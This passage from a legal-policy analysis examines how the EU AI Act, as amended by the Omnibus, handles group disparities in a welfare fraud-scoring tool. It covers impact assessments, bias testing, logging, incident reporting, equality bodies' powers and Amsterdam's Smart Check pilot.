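The Catalan data protection authority has released free software that takes a similar approach. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the software rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Software makes the method easier to use for a small municipality without a fundamental rights specialist. It may also encourage staff to pick a level from a menu without much thought, so the reasons they give for each level matter more than the level itself.

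Methods of this kind usually split likelihood into the probability of a harm and the number of people exposed to it, and severity into the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to undo it. The last of these is particularly useful to the agency, which can correct a payment that arrives three days late but may not be able to give a family its flat back. If the agency kept paying rent support during investigations, wrongful flags would be just as frequent, but the harm they cause would be much less severe. A software company would probably not list this among its oversight measures, because the payment rule is not part of the software.

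Rating likelihood and severity separately does not settle whether an interference is lawful. Someone also has to decide what overall level follows from, say, medium likelihood and high severity, and that rule involves a value judgement even when it is set out in a table.

### The data protection assessment and the Omnibus

The agency will also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires for processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Profiling benefit applicants almost certainly qualifies. The DPIA is stricter than the FRIA in several respects. The agency must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate, and consult the supervisory authority if a high risk remains. The FRIA, however, also covers harms that do not come from personal data and requires a description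 of human oversight.

Under the original Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" any DPIA that already met one of the article's obligations. Since the Omnibus, the deployer may instead cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The template must also offer this option where relevant. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, lists the change among the Omnibus's significant reforms and calls it "greater allowances" for these assessments.

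EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the FRIA, which it says industry wanted to remove or replace. It accepts that cross-references are a sensible way to avoid duplication, but worries that a deployer will claim its DPIA covers everything and never carry out a proper FRIA. A good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights, but EDRi says most organisations concentrate on data security in practice. An agency might then refer to 40 pages on encryption and access controls, which would not help applicants whom the tool wrongly flags.

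The new wording gives some protection against this. Deployers may cross-refer to the DPIA only where it already meets the obligation, so they cannot cite a section on encryption as an assessment of the risks to applicants born abroad. They must still complete all six elements. But somebody would have to read the DPIA to discover that the cited section was inadequate, and Article 27 does not oblige the market surveillance authority to check. EDRi's concern is therefore mainly about enforcement, and much depends on the template.

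The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the Act, has so far published only a draft of that template. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft appeared on 16 November 2026 with an explanatory notice, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through its elements. The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the final version is ready, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

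The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft and could draw on research into current practice. Riehle (2026) reports in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the agency published a study in January 2026 based on interviews with developers, vendors and users of AI in fields including public benefits.

Asking deployers who would notice each risk, and from what data, would greatly help identify group disparities. An agency would find it difficult to answer that a caseworker, who sees individual cases, would notice unequal flag rates. The AI Office may ask such a question to help deployers comply, but a questionnaire cannot create a legal duty that Article 27 does not contain.

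Data protection authorities are preparing their own form. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, opened a consultation on a DPIA template. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* reports that organisations would use it to describe their data, purposes and data flows and to analyse whether the processing is lawful. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* notes that using the draft is voluntary and does not change existing duties. The agency could therefore have one compulsory and one optional form for the same tool.

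A combined document can avoid some of the repetition without merging the two assessments. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, asks separately whether a project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. Its DPIA part covers two of the main gaps in Article 27, with headings for necessity and proportionality and for the opinion of data subjects. For the scoring tool, a good DPIA could therefore strengthen the FRIA, whereas EDRi fears that a poor one would weaken it.

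### Self-assessment

Critics object that the deployer assesses itself. By the time the agency writes its FRIA, it has probably chosen the tool and may have paid for it, so its staff have a strong incentive to find the risks manageable. Self-assessment can fail even when staff act in good faith. The Dutch officials who twice cleared DUO's student-grant profile of discrimination might well have reached the same conclusion in a FRIA.

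The best reply is that an outside assessor would not know how the benefit office works, and that the deployer has to put its claims on record. If a disparity comes to light in 2030, a court or a journalist can ask why the 2028 summary did not mention it. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can also obtain documents such as the FRIA when they need them for their work. Since the Omnibus, requests under the AI Act go through the market surveillance authority. EDRi expects this to cause delays, although rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

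The sanctions weaken this reply. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of listed duties. These include the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not those under Article 27. The Omnibus added some providers' duties to the list, but not Article 27. National law can still penalise a missing FRIA, but each Member State decides how severely, and whether to fine its own public authorities at all. For now, the FRIA seems more useful as evidence after something has gone wrong than as a way to prevent it.

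### Consulting the people affected

CECU also criticises the Act for not making participation mandatory. The Act's preamble says only that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The agency can therefore assess the effect on people born abroad without speaking to any of them.

Consultation could have given the agency's analysts information they lacked, though not the 6% and 3% figures, which no applicant knows. An advice centre for migrants would probably have told them that its clients receive money from relatives abroad, which the tool might treat as hidden income. It could also have explained that a letter announcing an investigation frightens some families into withdrawing their claims.

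Agencies may object that consultation is slow, which is a fair point for a small municipality. They may also object that it would help fraudsters learn how the tool works, but this concern is weaker because an agency can discuss what happens to people after they are flagged without revealing what triggers a flag. An agency can also do more than Article 27 requires. The Act limits the additional restrictions that Member States may place on AI, but a public body that examines a tool more closely before using it does not stop anyone from selling it.

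### Prediction without measurement

The objection most relevant to group disparities is that a FRIA only predicts harm. The agency writes it before the tool has scored any live applications, and may have only the provider's tests to rely on. If the provider tested the tool in a city with a different population, the actual disparity could be much larger or smaller than the one in the FRIA.

An assessment before first use does not have to rest on prediction alone, because the agency could run the tool on last year's applications without acting on the results. Before anyone lost a payment, it would learn how many people from each group the tool would have flagged. The old files would not reliably show which flags were wrong, since the agency never investigated most of the applicants. Checking a random sample of those applicants could fill some of that gap, as it could have done at DUO. Article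 27 does not require the agency to run this test or check a sample.

The duty to update is supposed to correct a bad prediction, but it applies only when the deployer considers that something has changed. Suppose after a year the tool wrongly flags 9% of honest applicants born abroad, while the figure in the FRIA is still 6%. An agency with an analyst would see the change and have to revise the document, but an agency without one would have no reason to think its figure was out of date. Article 27 does not clearly require it to check.

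## Duties that can reveal harm across many decisions

An impact assessment can predict that the scoring tool will wrongly flag 6% of honest applicants born abroad and 3% of the rest, but someone has to measure the actual error rates. Several other duties in the AI Act could lead to that measurement, at stages from before the software company sells the tool until after applicants have lost payments. A duty works only if the organisation that must check for harm has the right data and someone has the power to change or stop the tool.

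### The provider's search for bias before sale

Article 10 covers the data sets a provider uses to train, validate and test its system. Under paragraph 2(f), the provider must examine them for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Under paragraph 2(g), it must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

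This is the Act's clearest duty to look for disparities between groups, and it applies to the organisation that can most easily remove them. The software company could run the tool on its test files, compare wrongful flags by country of birth and remove the input on money transfers from abroad.

However, the duty concerns the company's data, which may come from another city and may not record where applicants were born. Article 10 also doesn't specify a measure of bias or a maximum gap between groups. Under Article 9, the company must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, but it could set a threshold only for overall accuracy, and the tool would meet that threshold.

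Paragraph 2(f) stresses cases in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have errors in 5% of their applications, and the agency investigates 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second. If the tool's flags are no better than chance, the agency will find about ten errors in the first group and five in the second. A new version of the tool, trained on these results with every uninvestigated application treated as correct, would learn that the first group makes twice as many errors. The company can prevent this only if it knows how the agency chose its cases.

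A market surveillance authority can demand full access to the company's data sets. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. But it does not have to examine either before the tool goes on sale.

### Logs and monitoring in use

Once the agency uses the tool, the evidence for a comparison lies in several places:

| What the comparison needs | Who has it |
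|---|---|
| Which applications the tool flagged | The agency or the software company, in the logs |
| Which flagged applicants were honest | The agency, in its investigation files |
| Which unflagged applicants were honest | Nobody, unless the agency checks a random sample |
| Which applicants were born abroad | The agency, if its form asks, or the population register |

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, the Act sets minimum contents for the logs, including who verified each match. It sets none for a benefit-scoring tool, so a log might show each score but not whether a caseworker overrode it. Without that record, an analyst could study bias in the tool's scores but not in the caseworkers' overrides.

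Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a small agency. An agency with 2,000 honest applicants a year would need about 17 months of logs to cover the roughly 2,800 honest applicants required for a reliable comparison, so it would never have enough if it deleted each log after six months.

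Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". The agency's duty to compare groups therefore depends heavily on what the software company writes there. If the instructions call for a comparison every four months, the agency must make it. If they mention only downtime and error messages, the agency could reasonably think checking those is enough.

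The same paragraph contains one of the Act's strongest protections. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The agency as a whole therefore has a duty, which Article 14 does not impose on the caseworker, to stop using the system.

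The meaning of "risk" here comes from general product-surveillance law, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. An agency that discovered the gap between 6% and 3% would therefore have to decide whether the gap was acceptable before it knew whether it had to suspend the tool. It is awkward to leave that decision to the agency, which would lose the tool if it found the gap unacceptable, although a court or authority could later disagree with its decision.

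### What the provider can learn from many deployers

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act's requirements. Since these include human oversight under Article 14, the provider should also check whether oversight works in practice. Corrêa and colleagues note that providers can use this monitoring to learn from deployers how effective the original oversight measures are, and to adapt them.

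Post-market monitoring also lets a provider combine data from users that each have few cases. Suppose ten towns use the tool and each has 500 honest applicants a year, with the same share born abroad. One town would need almost six years to detect the disparity reliably, but the ten together would need about seven months. Product manufacturers find rare faults in much the same way. The provider would still have to check each town's figures, because opposite disparities in two towns can cancel out in the combined data.

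The weakness is in how the provider gets the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". A contract could set a firmer duty by requiring each town to send totals by group every few months. The towns would not need to send individual files.

The Commission could also help by asking for error rates by group in its template for post-market monitoring plans. The amended Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the Commission to issue guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Before the Omnibus, the Commission had to lay down the template in a binding implementing act. The template would now carry less legal weight, but many providers would probably still follow it.

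### Sensitive data under Article 4a

A comparison by ethnic origin, religion or disability needs data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus moved that rule into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and six further conditions apply:

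- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
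- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a permits deployers to do this but does not require it, so an agency that never asks about ethnic origin does not breach the article. Providers of high-risk AI systems, however, have a separate duty under Article 10 to look for bias.

The European Parliament and Council justified the extension by arguing that a deployer's own actions can cause bias. In the benefit office example, the software company cannot foresee every local practice, such as an agency's decision to investigate some neighbourhoods more often. The Parliament and Council also consider bias detection a substantial public interest, which is a ground for using sensitive data under the GDPR.

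EDRi objects that the exception lets highly sensitive data into more stages of AI development and use, and may normalise this. It doubts that pseudonymisation is enough, because advanced AI tools can often identify people in a detailed data set. It also worries about systems that are not high-risk, because authorities have fewer ways to check how the providers of these systems use the data.

The objection is particularly serious for a welfare agency. To check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the agency might compile a list of the ethnic origins of the same applicants it investigates for fraud. People who remember the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority used nationality as a risk criterion, have good reason to distrust such a list. But without any information on origin, the agency could unknowingly disadvantage the same people.

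Group totals from a statistics office, like those in the student-grant case, avoid much of this conflict. An agency that can get such totals will struggle to show that it needs to collect sensitive data itself, so the exception in Article 4a may not allow it to. That exception is more useful for characteristics that no statistics office records, such as religion in many countries.

Many comparisons do not need Article 4a, because gender, age and nationality are not among the GDPR's special categories. The ordinary rules on personal data still apply. Country of birth is less clear, because it can reveal ethnic origin.

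### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare tool, Smart Check, for disparities between groups before the AI Act existed. The city built it to select benefit applications for further investigation, and hoped to investigate fewer people needlessly. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and published their findings in June 2025.

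The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain.

The city then checked for wrongful flags and found that the first version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, even though it had not been given data on their origin. To correct this, the developers gave less weight in the training data to past cases in which the city had found errors by people with a non-Western background, and more weight to similar cases involving people with a Western background. In tests, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

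In 2023 the city tried this version on real applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. That November the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

The disparity may have changed because the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations. Whatever the cause, examining the training data under Article 10 would not have been enough, since the corrected model had passed the city's tests. The city found the problem during the pilot because it kept comparing groups after it started using the model.

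Amsterdam also had advantages that many deployers lack. It had developed the model itself, so under the AI Act it would be both provider and deployer. It could see the training data, change the weights and stop the project without asking a supplier. The alderman had publicly promised a fair tool, which made it hard to defend one that failed the city's own test.

Even so, the city missed a disparity that the journalists' analysis found. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city's documents did not mention. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, opposed the project because it treated people who ask for help as potential fraudsters, an objection that a better score on a fairness test would not have answered.

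### When a disparity is a serious incident

If monitoring doesn't reveal the disparity, the next duty is to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death, serious harm to health and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the Member State where it occurred.

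The definition therefore covers discrimination, but only when it results from an incident or malfunction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction occurs when a system does not work as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. A tool that wrongly flags 6% of one group and 3% of another, as its documentation predicts, does not meet either description.

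The draft's examples support a broader reading. They include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Either system could be working as designed. The draft also lists misclassifications as incidents, and every wrongful flag is a misclassification. The broader reading fits the duty's purpose better, since the Commission wants the reports to warn authorities early about harmful patterns.

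A second limit is scale. The Act requires harm to health or property to be "serious", but does not use that word for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission nevertheless proposes that providers report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, so that minor cases do not overwhelm the authorities. This threshold may exclude a single applicant whom a tool treats unlawfully, but it suits disparities between groups fairly well. The draft does not define "large scale", so 120 wrongful flags a year may or may not qualify.

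An incident can still be reportable if a caseworker was involved. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a lender refusing credit based on a wrong credit score. But the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. If the tool flagged both groups equally but caseworkers then cleared fewer flags for people born abroad, the software company might argue that it had nothing to report.

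The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests across several Member States. These deadlines suit an overdose, which happens at a particular time. But the disparity has existed since the tool's first day, and the company may sincerely believe that it is justified and therefore not an infringement, so it could wait to report until a court decides otherwise.

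Medical device law already has a system for reporting injuries, so under the AI Act the infusion pump's manufacturer reports only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer would normally report an opioid overdose through the medical device system. If the pump relieved pain less well in one ethnic group, and this amounted to unlawful discrimination, the manufacturer would have to report it under the AI Act.

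Reporting an incident leads to action more quickly than most other duties do. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the public bodies that protect them.

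The guidance could still change these boundaries. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the European Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation in its Omnibus proposal later that month. The guidance would settle much of the uncertainty if it confirmed that a system can cause a reportable infringement while performing as documented.

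### Equality bodies and Article 77

An equality body, a public body that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination, may suspect a disparity before the agency does if several applicants come to it with similar stories. Article 77 gives equality bodies and other authorities that supervise fundamental rights access to information about Annex III systems when they need it for their work.

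Under the original Act, these authorities could request documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must send their requests under the Act to that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

EDRi considers this a weakening because an equality body now depends on another authority. It is especially concerned about systems used by police and migration authorities. Rights authorities keep direct powers under other laws, but these powers differ between countries. An equality body with strong national powers may therefore lose little, while one without them loses its direct route under the AI Act.

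There is also a case for the change. The new wording covers "information" as well as documentation, and the two authorities must now cooperate closely and assist each other. A market surveillance authority knows the technical files and can demand data sets that a small equality body might not know how to request. The provider deals with one authority instead of several.

How well this works will depend partly on which authority a country chooses. For police and migration systems, the authority must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, which should understand a request about rights. For a bank's credit-scoring model, it is normally the financial supervisor, which is mainly concerned with the stability of banks. The Act sets no fixed deadline for passing on documents, so a reluctant supervisor could delay a discrimination case considerably.

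If neither the software company nor the agency ever compared applicants by country of birth, even a complete file will not give the equality body that comparison. Article 77(3) then allows the body to make a reasoned request for the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system. The authority could, for example, run the tool on old applications and compare flag rates by country of birth. The right to request testing is probably the equality body's most valuable power under the Act, but the body has to suspect a problem before using it.

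Article 85 may help create that suspicion. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not have been affected personally, so a migrants' advice centre could submit 50 similar benefits cases together. The authority must take complaints into account but need not investigate each one. EU whistleblowing law also protects people who report breaches of the Act, such as an analyst whose manager has ignored a disparity.

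### Reviewing overall outcomes as part of human oversight

Under all these duties, some people have the data and others must compare it. One proposal is to treat the comparison as part of human oversight under Article 14. Alongside the caseworkers, a person or unit would regularly review the tool's overall outcomes. This would give legal force to the layered oversight that Baum and Laux recommend.

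The wording of Article 14 allows overseers to look for harm across many decisions. Paragraph 4 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so one overseer can examine individual files while another examines totals. Under point (a), overseers must be able to monitor the system's "operation" and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". People usually measure performance over many cases. By contrast, point (d) concerns the decision to disregard an output "in any particular situation". The legislature referred to single situations where it meant them, which suggests that monitoring under point (a) can be broader.

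It is more doubtful whether Article 14 requires such a review. A disparity that the provider has measured and documented is hardly an anomaly, and it is not unexpected. A provider could also argue that Articles 26(5) and 72 already cover monitoring over time, so Article 14 need not. A review unit would also be one of the organisational measures that, as Corrêa and colleagues noted, Article 14 does not expressly mention.

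The best argument for requiring review across many decisions comes from the article's purpose. Oversight must be effective, aim to minimise risks to fundamental rights and be commensurate with those risks. If a provider knows that its tool may discriminate in ways no caseworker could see, a measure that covers only single files is not commensurate with the risk. On this reading, the provider should at least build a way to export results by group and tell the deployer to have somebody review them. This interpretation is reasonable for a tool like the welfare agency's, but no court ruling or finished standard yet supports it.

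The reviewer would need more than a monthly chart. She would need the outcomes of investigations, a random sample of unflagged applications and a lawful source of information about groups. The logs would have to record what caseworkers did with each flag, so that she could separate the tool's errors from theirs. She would also need enough statistical training to recognise chance. If she tested for one disparity every four months for three years, an unbiased tool would still produce at least one "significant" result with a probability of:

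1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

This assumes the nine tests are independent and use the usual 5% threshold. A significant result should therefore lead first to a closer examination, unless the gap is so large that waiting would be reckless.

Above all, the reviewer would need authority. Article 26(2) already requires overseers to have it, but hers would have to include the power to suspend the tool, or direct access to someone who can. She should not work for the manager whose performance depends on how much fraud the tool finds. That independence may be unrealistic in a small municipality, but several towns could share a reviewer.

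A review of totals would still miss individual errors, such as when the tool counts an applicant's income twice, so it could not replace the caseworkers. It would have little statistical power to detect harm to small groups, such as disabled women born in a particular country, and it would overlook any group that nobody thought to test, as with parents in Amsterdam. It also could not detect people who never applied because they feared an investigation.

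It would also come too late for some applicants. By the first four-monthly review, the tool would already have wrongly flagged about 40 honest applicants born abroad, roughly twice as many as at the rate for everyone else. Suspending the tool would protect later applicants, but the agency would have to reopen old files to help those already wrongly flagged.

Finally, the reviewer could establish that a gap exists, but the agency's management would have to decide whether the agency can justify it and, if necessary, defend that decision in court.
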